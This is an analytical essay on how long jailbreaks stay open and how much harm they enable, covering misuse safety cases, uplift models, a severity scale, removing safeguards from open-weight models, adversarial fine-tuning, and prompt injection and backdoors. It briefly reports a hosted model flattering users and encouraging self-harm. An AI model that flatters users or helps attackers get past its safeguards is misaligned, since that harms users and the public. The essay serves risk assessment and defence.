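How much harm a faster repair prevents depends on how much help an attacker needs. Some projects need a model's help for weeks, so a quick repair can interrupt them. In other cases the attacker wants only the first answer, which a later repair can't take back. The earlier estimate of yearly harm from jailbreaks leaves out this difference. It multiplied the days each jailbreak works by a fixed amount of harm per person per day, so closing one in five days instead of ten always halves the estimated harm.

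### Weeks of help or a single answer

Suppose one new attacker starts looking for help every ten days, and all of them can use the same jailbreak. If each needs a single answer, the jailbreak helps nine of them if it works for 90 days and 18 if it works for 180, so harm is proportional to how long it stays open.

If each attacker needs 60 days of continuous help, only those who start at least 60 days before the repair can finish, which means three attackers in the first case and 12 in the second. If instead 20 people have already done everything else and need only one piece of information when the jailbreak appears, they all get it on the first day.

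| Jailbreak works for | One answer needed | 60 days of help needed | One answer needed, 20 people already waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3 attackers | 0 | 23 |
| 90 days | 9 | 3 | 29 |
| 180 days | 18 | 12 | 38 |

Closing the jailbreak after 90 days instead of 180 halves the number of attackers who get what they need in the first case. It cuts the number by three quarters if they need 60 days of help, but by only about a quarter if many attackers were already waiting when the jailbreak appeared.

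Safeguards also work better against long projects. In the public challenge to break Anthropic's earlier classifiers, hardly anyone who got past the first question got past all eight.

The 60-day case assumes that an interrupted attacker has to start again. An attacker who can pause and wait for the next jailbreak needs only 60 days of access in total. If a jailbreak is available on one day in ten, the project takes about 600 days. But an attacker who knows all the questions in advance could ask them on a single day. Quick repairs therefore protect best when later questions depend on how earlier steps turned out.

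### A safety case for slow attacks

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary company whose hosted model could help people cause large-scale harm. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A novice's project counts as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. The company must show that its model adds less than a set amount of expected harm.

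It first measures how long people take to get past the safeguards. Experts write harmful requests that cover the steps of a typical project, and testers try to get the protected model to answer them. Each answer receives a score between 0 (useless) and 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). Each tester's safeguard evasion cost curve plots the requests answered against the time spent.

Banning testers would interrupt the work, so the company instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. The company then combines and extrapolates the curves.

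The imaginary company also retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on new jailbreaks found by its output classifiers, on the internet and through a bounty programme. In the example, a novice can benefit from at most three answers a day, because the rest of the project takes time. A project with 60 requests therefore takes at least 20 days, and the novice needs 20 jailbreaks if each one works for one day. A tester could send all 60 requests through the first jailbreak in an afternoon, so during tests the company also retrains after every three answers.

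Daily retraining does not stop an attacker who has a working jailbreak and needs only one answer. It also requires the company to notice and fix each jailbreak within a day, which is faster than Anthropic managed in practice.

### From evasion time to risk

Clymer and colleagues then convert the time spent on evasion into uplift, the harm that the model adds to what would have happened without it. For any version of the model, the expected harm per year is

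Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage done by a successful one. p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) describes how many days people are willing to spend. Experts estimate all of these, with help from tests of what the model can do. They estimate p(t) twice, once for attackers with no model (p_none) and once for attackers with an unprotected model (p_pre).

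The curve for the protected model, p_post, comes from adding the evasion time:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose a novice makes Q requests per day, and E(r) is the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. If a project needs 60 requests and the novice makes three a day, it takes 20 days on an unprotected model. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, the novice needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success, and many will have given up by then. Uplift is the risk with the protected model minus the risk with no model.

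Equation 2 in the paper, which gives the risk with no model, wrongly uses the curve p_pre instead of p_none, which Clymer and colleagues define for this case. To illustrate the effect, suppose novices make 100 attempts a year, lasting 100 days on average. Each day adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success with no model and 0.05 points with an unprotected one. Evading the safeguards doubles the time needed, so each day with the protected model adds 0.025 points.

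| Model available | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Unprotected | 5 |
| Protected | 2.5 |

The uplift is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 successes a year, but the printed equation gives 2.5 − 5 = −2.5. Safeguards can only slow an attacker down, so the printed equation can never give a positive number and would make every model look safe. The equation is evidently a misprint, because the accompanying text describes the baseline as a world without the model.

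The corrected version still gives too low an estimate when safeguards are very strong. If evasion made every project ten times as long, the estimate would be only 0.5 successes a year with the protected model, half as many as novices achieve without any model. Real attackers would stop using the model in that case, so the company should use whichever of the two curves is higher.

### Three months to respond

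After release, the imaginary company keeps testing its safeguards. It promises that if the tests predict risk will exceed the limit, it will bring the risk down within a month, by restricting access if necessary. To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. Risk then rises gradually, because novices need time to benefit from the extra help. In the example, it reaches the limit after three months, so a response within one month is fast enough.

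Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary and the whole thing a toy model with very uncertain parameters. It rests on six assumptions about uplift:

- Success takes at least two weeks.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and novices start them at an even rate.
- Attempts are independent of each other.
- The model affects risk only by changing how long success takes.
- Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected model.
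- They make a fixed number of requests per day and would not benefit from more.

The simulation adds three more:

- Once the safeguards fail, the model is as helpful as the unprotected version.
- A novice's further progress depends only on their current chance of success and the model they have.
- The jailbreak does not change how many people make attempts, or when.

Clymer and colleagues accept that some of the six are false, but argue that a company can choose cautious values to compensate.

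The invented example helps to show which assumptions matter most. Suppose that the lengths of attempts follow an exponential distribution, ignoring the two-week minimum. The expected number of successes, as a yearly rate, s days after the jailbreak is then

2.5 + 2.5 × (1 − exp(−s/100))

If the company tolerates an uplift of three successes a year, the limit is four in total. The rate reaches it on day 92, close to the three months in the published simulation. Changing one thing at a time gives very different results:

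| Change to the example | Days until risk reaches the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 92 |
| The company tolerates an uplift of two instead of three | 22 |
| Novices start attempts twice as often once the jailbreak appears | 52 |
| Novices start attempts ten times as often | 23 |
| Attempts take a tenth of the time, with the same chance of success | 9 |
| The first answer gives the whole benefit | 0 |

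The one-month response therefore depends mainly on attacks being slow and on the jailbreak not attracting many new attackers. The second condition is doubtful if the jailbreak spreads publicly, because people who would not otherwise have tried an attack may do so. The limit, which the company sets itself, matters just as much. Whether attempts succeed independently of each other hardly matters, because it doesn't change the expected number of successes. Assuming that a jailbroken model is fully helpful is cautious, because many jailbreaks make the answers worse.

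The simulation's published pseudo-code also appears to double-count the progress a novice made before the jailbreak. If the simulation ran that way, it overstated the risk, and correcting the error would give the company more time.

The three-month limit starts when the jailbreak appears, but the one-month deadline starts when the company recognises the danger. That leaves the company about two months to notice the danger.

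The first month also does harm, even if the risk stays below the limit. In the invented example, about 27 attempts are under way at any time, and each day of unprotected help raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.025 percentage points. This adds about 0.2 expected successes in one month and 0.4 in two, in proportion to the time. The 92-day delay exists because the company set its limit as a yearly rate, which takes time to rise. A short window does disproportionately little harm only if attackers need some minimum amount of help to succeed.

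### Whether a biological attack needs months of help

Anthropic's case for its biological safeguards assumes that a jailbreak must stay open for some minimum time before it can cause serious harm. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic expected that producing a biological weapon would take months, and that a non-expert would probably need "dozens of queries" spread over weeks, if not months. The company therefore focuses on universal jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities mostly intact, and worries less about ones that work only briefly.

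Anthropic acknowledges in the same report that this might be wrong, since a non-expert might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without asking the model anything else. The company had no confident view on this, but thought that someone with months to spend would be far more likely to benefit from continuing help. If short sessions do help, its classifiers would still offer some protection, because they are also meant to block brief requests, but Anthropic said it would have less confidence in its safeguards.

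Anthropic's two-day planning trial is evidence for both views. Access to Claude Opus 4 without safeguards raised scores about 2.5-fold, close to the 2.8-fold threshold at which the company requires stronger safeguards. Even a short period of help can therefore improve a written plan considerably. But the plans still contained critical errors, and an attacker might need repeated help to find and correct them. Experts also disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing something. A good plan is less useful on its own when an attack depends heavily on that skill.

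Thezvi, commenting on Anthropic's August 2026 report, agrees that sustained help is probably more dangerous, but objects that an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few problems, in which case one conversation could make a large difference. The 20 people waiting in the earlier example are in this position. Anthropic's premise fits a beginner who needs guidance at every stage better than it fits someone who is already nearly capable.

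The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought eleven months of unfiltered contractor traffic were very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But if a short conversation can supply the missing piece, their length is weak evidence that the risk was low.

Faster repairs make this question more important. With a 30-day window, nobody in the first example who needed 60 days of help could finish, so all the remaining harm came from people who needed only one answer. Shortening the window further would not reduce the harm from those who were already waiting when it opened.

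### When one output is enough for a cyberattack

Cyberattacks show more clearly how a single answer can cause harm. Suppose a jailbreak works for one day, during which an attacker gets a model to find an unknown flaw in widely used server software and write a working exploit. The software vendor learns of the flaw 30 days later, when someone notices attacks. The vendor takes ten days to release a patch, and owners take an average of 25 more days to install it. Each server is therefore exposed for an average of 30 + 10 + 25 = 65 days under the simple exposure formula.

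Whether the AI provider closed the jailbreak after one day or after 30 makes no difference for this exploit. A longer delay matters only because the attacker could obtain more exploits. The provider can still reduce the harm if it kept a record of the conversation. If staff find the conversation within two days and warn the software vendor, whose patch is now the most useful repair, exposure falls from 65 days to 37.

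In the uplift model, the chance of success would jump as soon as the attacker got the first answer, so the only evasion time that counts is E(1), the time needed to get a single request past the safeguards. That time can be short, since the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, because a developer probably could not update its safeguards fast enough. They left this problem for future work.

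A complete safety case for cyberattacks would also have to cover many routes to harm, so it is hard to write a representative set of requests. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing malware tasks that are unusually easy or close to innocent programming. If testers cannot get the model to help with those, attackers probably cannot get help with harder tasks.

Many cyberattacks still need more than one output, because an intruder may want help with getting in, moving through the network, avoiding detection and copying data out. Closing the jailbreak partway through could stop such an attack. Anthropic considers AI help across all these stages more dangerous than help with exploits alone. But only one misuse case in its September 2026 threat report involved its Fable or Mythos models, and that was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. The cases therefore provide little evidence about what a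 single answer from Anthropic's most capable models could do.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

If the time a jailbreak can safely stay open ranges from less than an hour to a month, providers need a way to judge how urgent each one is. They had no agreed method when the Fable 5 dispute began, and CNAS noted two weeks after the suspension that the severity of that jailbreak was still contested. When the model returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which, according to Quartz (2026), it is working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

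The scale has four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Other tools do as much, or an expert must sort good outputs from bad | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
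| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | The user needs time and skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily attackers can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

The scores add up to one of five severity levels: CJS-0 (none), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that provides no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the calculated level but cannot lower it.

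Most of the axes correspond to factors in the harm estimate. Capability gain and breadth affect the harm each person can do per day, and discoverability affects how many people can do it. Ease of weaponization affects how soon someone can turn an answer into an attack. No axis directly measures how many answers an attack needs. Breadth comes closest, since a technique that works on many tasks is more likely to cover every step of a long attack.

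Adding the scores could therefore underrate harm from a single answer. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, even if half the world uses the affected software. Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise the level for a sufficiently severe output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They can also raise it if a jailbreak will take a long time to fix or is more dangerous in combination with others. The time a jailbreak is likely to stay open therefore affects its rating only if assessors choose to take it into account.

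The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has since proposed its own scale. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard way of rating software flaws. The Forum's scale grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time of the assessment, so its hypothetical jailbreak for finding the Log4j flaw falls to CJS-0 once every scanner can detect the flaw. The uplift model similarly subtracts the harm attackers could do without the AI model. This baseline changes over time, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) also notes that a capability that is advanced today may later become commonplace among defenders.

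The harm a jailbreak adds per day can fall while it stays open, because other public tools may catch up. If they catch up after six months, a jailbreak that works for two years adds to attackers' abilities only during those six months. A lower rating means that this jailbreak no longer makes much difference, not that attackers have become less dangerous.

The comparison is sound only if attackers can get the same output elsewhere without another jailbreak. Suppose two models can each write a certain exploit, but only when jailbroken. If assessors compare each model with the jailbroken version of the other, both jailbreaks get CJS-0, and neither provider has a reason to fix its jailbreak quickly. But if both providers fixed their jailbreaks, attackers could no longer get the exploit from either model.

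## What an open-weight developer gives up and what it keeps

Administrators who left Log4j unpatched put their own servers at risk, so they had a reason to install the fix even when doing so delayed them. Someone who downloads an AI model to misuse it has a reason to keep the old version, because the harm falls on other people and a safer version would be less useful for the attack.

### Why attackers never install the fix

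Owners in Lohn and Jackson's model eventually install the patch, but attackers can choose to keep an old open-weight model forever, so their adoption rate β is zero. The exposure therefore lasts until the end of the period T being counted. If someone gets past the safeguards on day 10, the exposure over five years is 1,815 days, compared with 25 days per jailbreak in the earlier example of a hosted model.

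The first jailbreak of an open-weight model keeps working, so later ones don't add to the exposure. Delaying the first jailbreak reduces exposure only slightly. If attackers find it on day 100 instead of day 10, exposure over five years falls by 5%.

Attackers also don't each have to remove an open-weight model's safeguards themselves. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, every novice has to spend time getting past a hosted model's safeguards. With an open-weight model, one skilled person can disable the safeguards and share the altered copy, which saves everyone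 who uses it that time.

An attacker may still download the developer's next model if it is more capable. The exposure continues because the attacker can go back to the old copy whenever the new one refuses a request.

In practice, T ends when the old model stops being useful, either because attackers have better tools or because defenders have closed the weaknesses it helped to exploit, and the developer controls neither of these.

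### Which parameters remain

The table compares a provider's control over a hosted model with a developer's control over misuse of published weights.

| Parameter | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Logs, bug bounty, threat intelligence | No view of private use |
| Fix development delay | Shorter with more staff | The same, but a fix doesn't change existing copies |
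| Adoption rate | Central update | Zero among attackers |
| People able to misuse the model | Account bans, identity checks | Anyone with the file and enough computing power |
| Withdrawal | Ends access for everyone | Ends official downloads only |
| Time until the first jailbreak | Safeguards can improve after release | Depends on safeguards trained in before release |
| Harm per person per day | Blocked topics, fallback to a weaker model | Depends on what the model learned before release |
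| Release date | Reversible | Free choice, but only once |

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, describes the options in the first five rows as "lost permanently" on release. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

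Some weak forms of control remain after release. If the developer and the main download sites remove a model, it becomes harder to find, although existing copies still work and can spread. Hugging Face, the largest of these sites, struggles to identify the models that break its rules among the huge number it hosts.

Researchers can also trace models to some extent by embedding a watermark in the weights, which helps identify a copy later, or by comparing the weights of two models to work out whether one descends from the other. These methods show how a model spreads in public, but they reveal much less about someone who runs a copy at home and publishes nothing.

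Not every developer uses the controls that remain. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI tested the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on tasks involving cyberattacks and biology with dangerous uses, and the model refused none of them. AISI also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

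### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can try to stop a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). As a stand-in for dangerous material, they chose biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

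A simple program first searched every training document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept. The strictest filter discarded the rest. A milder version used a small classifier to keep the harmless documents among them in the last part of the training data. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

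The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions, which they first had to correct because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. On a corrected version that did not show the model the alternative answers side by side, the filtered models did about as well as chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated knowledge.

They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, in up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier defences, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has acquired it. Those defences wore off quickly even when the models were trained on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, so a well-meaning user could remove them by accident.

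This resistance is modest in absolute terms, since the whole attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, or around $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think the training material may be a bigger obstacle, because the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create. But only one attacker has to pay if others can copy the result.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it to read. O'Brien and colleagues found that one of the older defences helped against this, but every combination of defences they tested failed against combined attacks. They point out that a person who can find the right text may not need the model much. The model could still help, though, if it understands the text better than the person does.

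The experiment is also limited because its models were much weaker than current ones and its questions tested facts rather than the practical ability to do harm. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to obey harmful requests. It may be of little use in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

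Even so, filtering has an advantage over safeguards that merely take longer to remove. If filtering halves the harm an attacker can do per day, it halves the total over the five years, whereas delaying the first jailbreak by 90 days reduced that total by only 5%.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become if an attacker modified it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing. OpenAI staff trained one version to stop refusing harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. They then trained further versions to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking.

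OpenAI compared these versions with o3, a hosted model it had judged to be below its high-risk threshold. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and did worse on the others. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already do with open models.

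The comparison probably exaggerates even that small addition, because OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same dangerous training. But it covers only what OpenAI's staff managed to draw out of the model, and attackers may find better methods.

OpenAI had also used about half as much of several biology datasets as usual when training gpt-oss. The reduction had no substantial effect on the model, which did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained on the full amount. This looks inconsistent with O'Brien and colleagues' success with filtering, and Casper and colleagues take the difference as a sign that filtering depends heavily on how developers do it. Halving the datasets may have made little difference because many of the remaining documents contained the same facts.

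A year later, neither experiment had become normal practice. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published such a test from before release. They also reported that independent testers still broke defences added after the main training within several hundred steps, though the inventors often claimed resistance to thousands. Nobody had found a lasting defence against giving a model the missing information.

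The reassuring result for gpt-oss also dates from a time when OpenAI believed that the best models were far less skilled than expert hackers. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing, in the hosted models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A model with those abilities would need a new assessment, regardless of the gpt-oss result.

### Choosing the release date

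A developer can also delay the release. Each day of delay removes a day of exposure caused by that model, provided no equal model comes out in the meantime, and gives defenders another day to prepare. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages, first to a small group or through a hosted service, so that the developer can still change its mind after seeing how people use it.

The Chinese company Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Selected security partners initially had access to it in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (14 August 2026). *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), lists GLM-5.3 among that month's open-weight releases, so the partners' head start was probably a few weeks at most. That is too short for many defenders, judging by the Qualys records,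 in which about a third of instances were still open after four weeks.

Some technical compromises also exist between hosting and full release. A developer can publish some layers of a model and keep the rest on its own servers, so nobody can run the model without the developer. But outsiders may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and sending data back and forth slows the model down. Encryption could in theory let people have their own copy of a model that works only on inputs the developer has approved, but existing methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, about a hundredth of the size of the small models in *Deep Ignorance*.

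### When the person running the model is the victim

The reversal applies only to misuse. Many people run open-weight models for ordinary purposes, and attackers may target them.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it against its user's wishes. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only in response to a particular trigger. Casper and colleagues consider open-weight models more prone to such tampering because several groups often alter and republish the same model, and any of them could add a backdoor.

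| | Misuse | Attack on the model's user |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the copy | The attacker | The victim |
| Wants the fix | No | Yes |
| Keeps outside safeguards running | No | Usually |
| Exposure ends | When the model is no longer useful | When the user installs the fix |

In the right-hand column, the developer is in much the same position as an ordinary software vendor. It can publish a corrected version, and each user who switches is better protected. It can also publish classifiers along with the weights, which a company protecting its own email has good reason to run, although an attacker would not.

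Suppose attackers discover a prompt injection, the developer releases a corrected model 20 days later, and users take another 60 days on average to adopt it. Users are then exposed for an average of 80 days. If a third of them use a variant that somebody else has to rebuild from the corrected model, and rebuilding takes another 30 days, the average rises to 90. Security fixes for Android phones also take longer to arrive because other companies have to rebuild the software first.

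Switching to a new model can be harder than installing a patch, because a company may have to train the new model on its own documents and test its products again. With open weights, the provider cannot change or retire a model that people depend on. AISI counts this as a benefit, but it also means that fixes don't reach anyone automatically.

Many users may not know which original model their variant descends from, so they may not realize that a fix concerns them, as happened with Log4j. Methods for tracing a model's ancestry could help, and they are more useful for this than for catching attackers because the people who run affected copies want to be found.

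### How long a hosted provider's fixes matter

An open-weight model can also make fixes to other companies' hosted models less valuable. Once attackers can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards, they no longer need a jailbreak for the hosted one.

Researchers estimate how long this takes by finding when the best hosted models first matched the best open model's score. For cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October 2026. In July, AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months with earlier models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It warned that open models might take longer to match the jumps of April 2026.

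The gap in general ability appears to be shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. *Open-weight models*, a list by the research group Epoch AI of its own findings, gives an average gap of four months for early 2026 and about three months for October 2025.

Suppose people find a new jailbreak for a hosted model once a month and the provider fixes each one in three days. At least one jailbreak then works 9.5% of the time. If an equally capable open model appears after 180 days, the fixes reduce the time attackers can use the hosted model before then from 180 days to about 17, preventing about 163 days of exposure. After that, the fixes prevent no further exposure because attackers can use the open model instead.

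In general, if L is the lag in days, λ the number of new jailbreaks per day and W the average time each stays open, the fixes avoid

L × exp(−λW)

exposed days. The table compares repairs that take three days with repairs that take 30, again with one new jailbreak a month.

| Lag of the open model | Days avoided, three-day repairs | Days avoided, 30-day repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 93 days | 84 | 34 |
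| 120 days | 109 | 44 |
| 180 days | 163 | 66 |
| 210 days | 190 | 77 |

Faster repair gains 97 days with a six-month lag but only 50 with a three-month lag. A longer lag therefore makes fast fixes more valuable, and vice versa.

On these figures, restrictions and fixes can still provide protection for most of the first six months, which is long enough for owners to install many patches. The title of the Risky Business security newsletter's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* therefore goes too far in claiming that progress in open models has settled the argument over restricting Anthropic's most capable cyber model.

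The calculation assumes, among other things, that the hosted model would be open to attack from its first day if nobody fixed anything. For a model that resists jailbreaks for weeks, the calculation would overstate how much the fixes help, because the original safeguards provide some of the protection.

Another assumption is that the open model is equally good for the attacker's purpose, which benchmark scores may not establish. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be more accurate. A lag of nine months would raise the number of avoided days to about 244.

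Safeguards can also distort the comparison. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that one widely used index scores Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as customers receive them, including any switch to a weaker model. Those scores reflect what an attacker gets without a jailbreak. The lag calculation needs the models' scores with a jailbreak, which may be higher, so the published gap may be too short.

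Attackers must also pay to run the open model, but the cost seems to be a small obstacle. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

Finally, the calculation follows one hosted model, while providers keep releasing better ones. A particular level of ability loses its protection after 180 days, but a provider that stays six months ahead always has some abilities that no open model offers, and its fixes continue to protect those.

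The severity of a model's misuse depends on the tools attackers already have, so a provider should concentrate on blocking requests that open models cannot yet fulfil. Anthropic applies this idea to Fable 5, aiming to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models could not find. If many models can already find a flaw, Anthropic considers it beneficial for Fable 5 to find it too, so that somebody can repair it. The list of requests worth blocking therefore changes whenever a better open model comes out.

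### The case for publishing weights

OpenAI's main argument for releasing gpt-oss was that it added little risk beyond that of existing open models. This is a sound way to judge one release. If Moonshot had kept its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to itself, attackers could still have used Ergo, which was only 84 days further behind on Raschka's measure. Other open models may have been even closer.

The weakness of the argument is that every developer can use it in turn. If each new model lets attackers do 5% more than the last, each release looks minor, but after 20 releases attackers can do more than two and a half times as much. Each developer is right that holding back alone would gain only a little time. An agreement among all of them could gain much more, but it would be much harder to reach.

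Defenders need capable models too, and they can lose access to a hosted one overnight. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the US government's order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. No government or company could have withdrawn GLM-5.2 in the same way. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face has used GLM-5.2 to defend its systems. However, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged the model significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest American hosted models.

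Published weights also let outsiders examine a model without asking permission. AISI says some of its safety research requires them, and O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study how filtering works. With a hosted model, outsiders often depend on what the company discloses, as they did when Anthropic left its contractors' traffic unfiltered for eleven months. Scrutiny of an open model can improve the next release and warn honest users, though it cannot fix the copies that attackers hold.

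Many of the benefits are unrelated to security. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava diseases with a model that runs offline on a phone. These examples support open release in general, but they are weaker support for releasing the models most capable of cyberattacks, because a model small enough for a phone rarely has dangerous abilities.

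The most ambitious argument is that open models make society more resilient, so each day of exposure does less harm. Clymer and colleagues mention this argument but leave it out of their safety case. The Firefox browser is an example of how society could become more resilient. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Nobody can patch every copy of GLM-5.3, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

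Window models can account for defenders' adaptation by letting the danger of each exposed day decline. Suppose the danger halves every year, starting on the day a new ability first appears in any model. If the weights are public from that day, the total danger over all future years equals about 527 days at the original level. If the model is hosted for the first 180 days, with a jailbreak available 9.5% of the time, and its weights are then released, the total is about 389 days. The delay reduces the total danger by roughly a quarter because defenders use the first six months to prepare.

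But the delay helps only if defenders prepare during it. Advocates of open release argue that people adapt faster when they can use the models themselves. In this example, immediate release would do less harm than delay if it made the danger halve in less than about 270 days instead of a year. Nobody has measured either figure, and both probably differ between fields, since a browser can update itself within days while new vaccines and laboratory controls take far longer.

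AISI sees the lag as time to prepare and repeats official advice to strengthen basic security and use AI for defence. Organisations will probably not manage this in six months, since in Verizon's latest data they fully fixed a smaller share of known exploited flaws than a year earlier.
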